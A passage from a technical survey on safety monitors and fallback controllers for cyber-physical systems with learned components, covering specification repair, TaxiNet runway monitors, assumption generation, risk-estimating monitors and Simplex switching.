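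One of their examples is an arbiter, a circuit that controls two devices' access to a bus, a shared communication line on a chip. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant access to both devices at once, and grant no access while the bus is locked. The designer assumed that the bus is always active (G a), but then the bus locks. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule about the locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues point out that it is enough to weaken the assumption to G F a, which means that the bus may lock but always becomes active again. The arbiter can then wait and still meet every guarantee.

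They also suggest assuming that the bus is active whenever the arbiter grants access, and say that this too preserves every guarantee. But this assumption is logically equivalent to the rule that the arbiter grants no access while the bus is locked. Suppose the bus stays locked forever while a device is waiting. If the arbiter obeys the rule, the device never gets access and the formula is false. The arbiter can make the formula true only by granting access anyway, which breaks both the rule and the assumption. The repair therefore depends on the behaviour that the well-separation check is meant to catch.

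Georgescu and colleagues tested their program on five small specifications. They compared it with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and then, if necessary, as few guarantees as possible.

| Case | Guarantees after baseline | Guarantees after learned revision | Specifications explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | Weakened | All kept | 831 |
| Lift | All kept | All kept | 21 |
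| Mine pump | Weakened | All kept | 4,571 |
| Traffic light, one road | Weakened | All kept | 12 |
| Traffic lights, two roads | All kept | All kept | 21 |

The result for the mine pump is weaker than it looks. One guarantee requires the pump to run when the water is high, and another requires it to stop when there is methane. No controller can satisfy both when the two conditions occur together. The designer had assumed they never would, but in the recorded violation they did. A revised specification that keeps both guarantees can be realizable only if its new assumption also fails in that situation, so the pump has no more guidance than before. A well-separation check on the revised specification would reveal this.

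Georgescu and colleagues also disagree with Seshia about which assumption is best. He wants the weakest sufficient one, whereas they prefer the strongest one that allows for the observed violation. They argue that a single observation may fit several weakenings. A program that picks a very permissive one may have to give up a guarantee when it next observes something unexpected. For a car with a monitor, the stronger assumption would mean more alarms.

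The search is too slow to run while a system is operating. The mine pump has only three variables, yet the program explored thousands of specifications for it. Engineers would have to predict likely violations and prepare the revisions in advance, which is hardest in the environments Seshia proposed IEM for.

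## Monitors for systems with learned components, and what to do when one raises an alarm

The minimum-cut algorithm needs a game in which a program can work out every position and every legal move. In the car-following example, the controller received the other cars' exact positions. A machine that uses a neural network for vision instead receives camera images, and the network turns each one into an estimate that may be wrong. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a runway, and the network may contain millions of learned numbers, so in practice a program can't build the graph that the algorithm would cut.

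Seshia's group replaced the analysis with experiments. Their software simulates the system in many environments, records where safety fails, and learns a monitor that predicts the failures from data the system can observe. In their 2021 paper, they tried this on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway.

### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing developed the experimental taxiing system for a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. A camera on the right wing supplies images to a neural network called TaxiNet, which estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline. A controller then steers the aircraft towards the line. Φ requires the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and to stay there.

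The group described the environments in its Scenic language. The program varied the clouds, the rain and the time of day (from 6 am to 6 pm), and started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. After 500 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, the software prepared the training data in three stages.

1. It kept only data that the aircraft could reliably observe in operation, such as the weather and the time. The group advises against using the camera images or TaxiNet's own output, since a monitor meant to judge the network should not depend on them.
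2. It cut each run into short stretches and labelled each stretch by what happened soon afterwards. For a stretch ending at step 100, it skipped 5 steps, the prediction horizon, and looked at steps 106 to 115. The label was "safe" if the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of those 10 steps. The skipped steps give a fallback controller time to act, and the 8-of-10 rule ignores brief lapses.
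3. Two identical stretches can have different labels if the selected data leave out whatever made the difference. A cautious designer can label both unsafe at this stage.

A learning program used these data to build decision trees, which classify a situation by a series of simple tests, such as whether it is after noon. The group rejected methods that must reproduce every label exactly, because simulations are noisy and the number of possible inputs grows quickly. Even a rough division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations.

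The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway in most simulations. The aircraft's shadow caused these errors, and alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud. The group had found the same weakness by hand in an earlier study and removed it by retraining TaxiNet on images from those conditions.

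Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Black skid marks covered the centreline there, and TaxiNet's estimates were wrong. The group added the skid marks to the monitor's inputs and lengthened the stretches from 1 step to 10. The second monitor raised an alarm after 10 steps on the skid marks, and a substitute controller brought the aircraft back to the centre. Once the aircraft had passed the marks, the monitor switched control back to TaxiNet.

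The paper gives no error rates for either monitor, so these results demonstrate the monitors but don't show how reliable they are. The second alarm came only after the aircraft had driven over the marks for 10 steps. A real aircraft would also need a map of the marks or another detector to recognize them.

A monitor can't detect a problem with a variable that nobody gave it. The Scenic program did not include skid marks, and the group found the problem only because the simulator's runway happened to have them. If the simulated runway had been clean, those failures would not have occurred, and no amount of training data from the simulator would have revealed the danger. IEM was meant for this case, but Seshia and colleagues treat it as a separate direction for future work, on which they had taken only "very preliminary" steps.

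### Statistical guarantees and proofs

The group later refined its learning method. In 2022 it improved candidate monitors using counterexamples, which are cases a monitor gets wrong. In 2023 it combined several monitors into an ensemble and derived a bound on the ensemble's estimated risk of error that falls exponentially with the number of monitors. But if all the monitors lack the same input, they can all miss the same danger.

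A similar loop can produce an assumption that people can read. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) label simulated input signals as good or bad, according to whether the system's output meets its requirement. Their program then tries formulas in a temporal logic, short ones first, until one separates the good signals from the bad accurately enough. For a component that only delays its input by one second, the requirement "the output is positive from second 1 to second 100" leads to the assumption "the input is positive from second 0 to second 99". A second program searches for an input that satisfies the formula but causes a failure. If it finds one, the first program resumes learning with the new example.

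The loop ends when the search has used up its simulations without finding a counterexample, which does not prove that none exists.

Learned monitors usually come with a guarantee called "probably approximately correct". Given enough training data, the monitor will, with high probability, be right about most runs drawn from the same distribution as that data. The guarantee therefore does not extend to a runway unlike the simulated ones.

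We can calculate the size of such a guarantee for a simple test. If a system is safe in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n safe runs in a row is pⁿ. Suppose 500 fresh simulations all end safely. Setting p⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.994, so a tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of runs fail. A fleet that taxied 1,000 times a day could therefore have up to about six failures a day.

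*ScenicProver* (2025), by Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, again including Seshia, combines proof and testing to analyse an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow, and the learned camera system has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings, so when the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera's reading. The researchers prove this part in the proof-checking language Lean and use simulations to test the remaining conditions. This gives a stronger result than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

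Writing the Lean proofs for this example by hand took a long time, but the AI programming tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for a drone example of similar complexity in a few minutes. That removes one practical obstacle to using proofs. Vin and colleagues note, however, that the test results still hold only for the simulated system.

### An assumption about the network's output

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) also study TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, but they derive Ψ without simulating the environment. They model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, not the camera or the network, and ask which sequences of estimates from the network would keep the aircraft safe. Here Φ requires the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and to turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

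Their algorithm works backwards from the states that violate Φ to the estimates that would lead to them before the network had another chance to prevent the violation. It forbids those estimates and permits all others. The result is the weakest assumption on the network's outputs, because it rules out only sequences that can make the modelled aircraft unsafe.

In the simplest version, the taxiway has three bands (left, centre and right), and the aircraft can point left, straight ahead or right. It starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that it is in the left band. The controller turns right, which moves the aircraft into the right band, pointing right. Only a left turn can now keep it on the taxiway. If the next estimate would produce any other command, it violates Ψ and the monitor raises an alarm.

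The designer doesn't have to list the possible causes of a bad estimate, because a shadow, a skid mark or something nobody has thought of can all lead to the same forbidden sequence. In this respect, the approach of Păsăreanu and colleagues is closer to IEM than the learned monitors are.

The assumptions are also small. The researchers divided the taxiway ever more finely and computed Ψ on a laptop each time.

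| Bands across the taxiway | Possible network outputs | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in Ψ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

At run time, the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, which is why TaxiNet is needed to estimate it. Checking an assumption about both true and estimated positions would require another sensor, so the researchers also derived the version described here, which involves only the estimates.

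This version can work because the monitor has one state for each situation the aircraft can safely reach. Three bands and three directions give nine combinations, but the modelled aircraft can never be in the left band pointing right or in the right band pointing left. That leaves seven, the number of states in Ψ, and the same subtraction gives 301 in the largest case. The monitor infers the steering commands from the estimates and uses them to track the aircraft from its known starting point by dead reckoning.

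This works because the modelled aircraft starts in a known place and obeys every command exactly. A crosswind could push a real aircraft into another band without the monitor detecting it. A model that allowed for drift would lead to a stronger assumption, possibly one that no network could satisfy. The method covers unknown causes of bad estimates, but an unknown influence on the aircraft's motion can still invalidate the proof.

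The alarm also comes late, as any alarm based on a weakest assumption must. In the example, the aircraft is already in the right band and pointing right, and the next command must be a left turn. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat an alarm as the end of the run and do not model what the aircraft does afterward.

They did examine how often the monitor would interrupt the aircraft. Using 11,108 images, they estimated how often the network confuses one position with another. They list a 68 per cent probability that the network places the aircraft in the centre when it is in the left band. The chance of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. Some increase is unavoidable, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of an alarm at each step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one over 1,000 steps. Whether the monitor is usable depends on how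 often it raises an alarm during a normal taxi run.

### Estimating the risk when the state is hidden

Many proofs depend on conditions that a machine cannot observe directly. In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues point out that some verified properties concern hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others take too long to check. A monitor can at best estimate the probability that such properties hold.

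*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) builds a separate monitor for each assumption in a proof and combines the results. If a safety proof needs two assumptions and the monitors output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that they hold, multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.72 that the proof applies, provided the assumptions are independent. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety better than the individual ones.

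*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), by Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, describes a monitor that directly estimates the risk of a violation. Two of the team also worked on the 2021 taxiing study. The monitor uses a model, learned from simulations, of how the system moves between states that the monitor can't see. Each transition has a range of probabilities, which narrows as the simulations supply more data. From its observations, the monitor calculates the highest risk that these ranges allow. The ranges stay wide in situations that the simulations rarely reached, so the monitor errs towards an alarm. In one test with two robots, an ordinary model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases.

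One benchmark simulates an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. The researchers compared their monitor with two that learn directly from observations, and with an ideal monitor that makes the best possible use of the same noisy observations. The table averages error rates over every possible alarm threshold, from raising an alarm at any risk to never raising one, so even the ideal monitor has a high rate of missed dangers.

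| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Model with ranges | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The new monitor comes close to the ideal, though it is slightly too cautious. The neural network misses far fewer dangers, but only by raising about three times as many false alarms.

Skurka and colleagues prove that their monitor converges to the ideal one as the number of simulations grows, provided the learned model has the same states as the real system. When they withheld some variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor underestimated the risk in some cases. This is another instance of the skid-mark problem, which the guarantee does not cover. Larger systems are also difficult. On a landing benchmark with 10,760 states, every learning method gave estimates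 far from the ideal, and a benchmark with 21,520 states exceeded the 12-hour time limit.

### Switching to a fallback

A monitor makes a system safer only if the system responds to its alarms. The usual arrangement, called Simplex, has two controllers and a switch. The advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, normally runs the system. The fallback controller is simpler and less capable, but engineers have verified it. When the monitor raises an alarm, the switch gives control to the fallback, and may return it to the advanced controller once the danger has passed. The advanced controller does not need to be verified, as long as the switch acts while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

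SOTER, a robot programming framework that Seshia helped develop, builds this arrangement into the software. A SOTER program consists of processes that run independently and exchange messages. The programmer combines an advanced controller, a safe controller and a decision module into one unit with specified timing. Seshia and colleagues require that the decision module be able to switch controllers at any moment, switch as early as necessary, and otherwise use the advanced controller as much as possible.

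One milder response than a complete switch is a "shield", which blocks or changes a single dangerous command and leaves the advanced controller in charge. Zheng and colleagues suggest using shields for local problems and the fallback for more serious ones, such as the failure of an assumption that the safety argument depends on.

The designer must also decide how much risk justifies an alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues hold that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". In the 2021 taxiing study, the group likewise adjusted the learning so that the trees raised more false alarms but missed fewer departures from the runway. But Seshia and colleagues do not want a monitor that catches every danger no matter how many false alarms it raises, because people tend to ignore one that sounds too often. If one stretch of road in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches every dangerous stretch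 but also sounds on 5 per cent of the safe ones will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one.

A false alarm can itself be dangerous if the fallback is to brake hard in dense traffic. A designer who can compare the harm from a missed danger with the harm from a false alarm can calculate the level of risk at which the monitor should sound. If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, and an alarm always averts the harm, the monitor should sound when the estimated risk exceeds 1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues recommend using tests to set such thresholds where they can't be derived by proof, but stress that a tested threshold is not a formal guarantee.

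A human is a poor fallback when the lead time T is short. The car in Seshia's lidar example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Li and colleagues cited reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds in 2014, which add another 20 to 50 m before the driver brakes. The alarm must therefore come 60 to 90 m before the obstacle, which requires a stronger Ψ and causes more false alarms. A driver who was not watching the road also has to work out what is wrong. The taxiing study used a simple program in place of a human, so it did not test how quickly a pilot would take over. Zheng and colleagues still list predicting handovers among problems that need research.

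An automatic fallback reacts faster, but its safety proof also depends on assumptions. The 40 m stopping distance assumes a dry road. If the monitor raises the alarm because the car has begun to slide on ice, the car may need far more than 40 m to stop. A fallback that relies on the same camera as the advanced controller may also receive the same wrong estimates. The designer therefore needs a second assumption under which the fallback is safe and which still holds when Ψ has failed.
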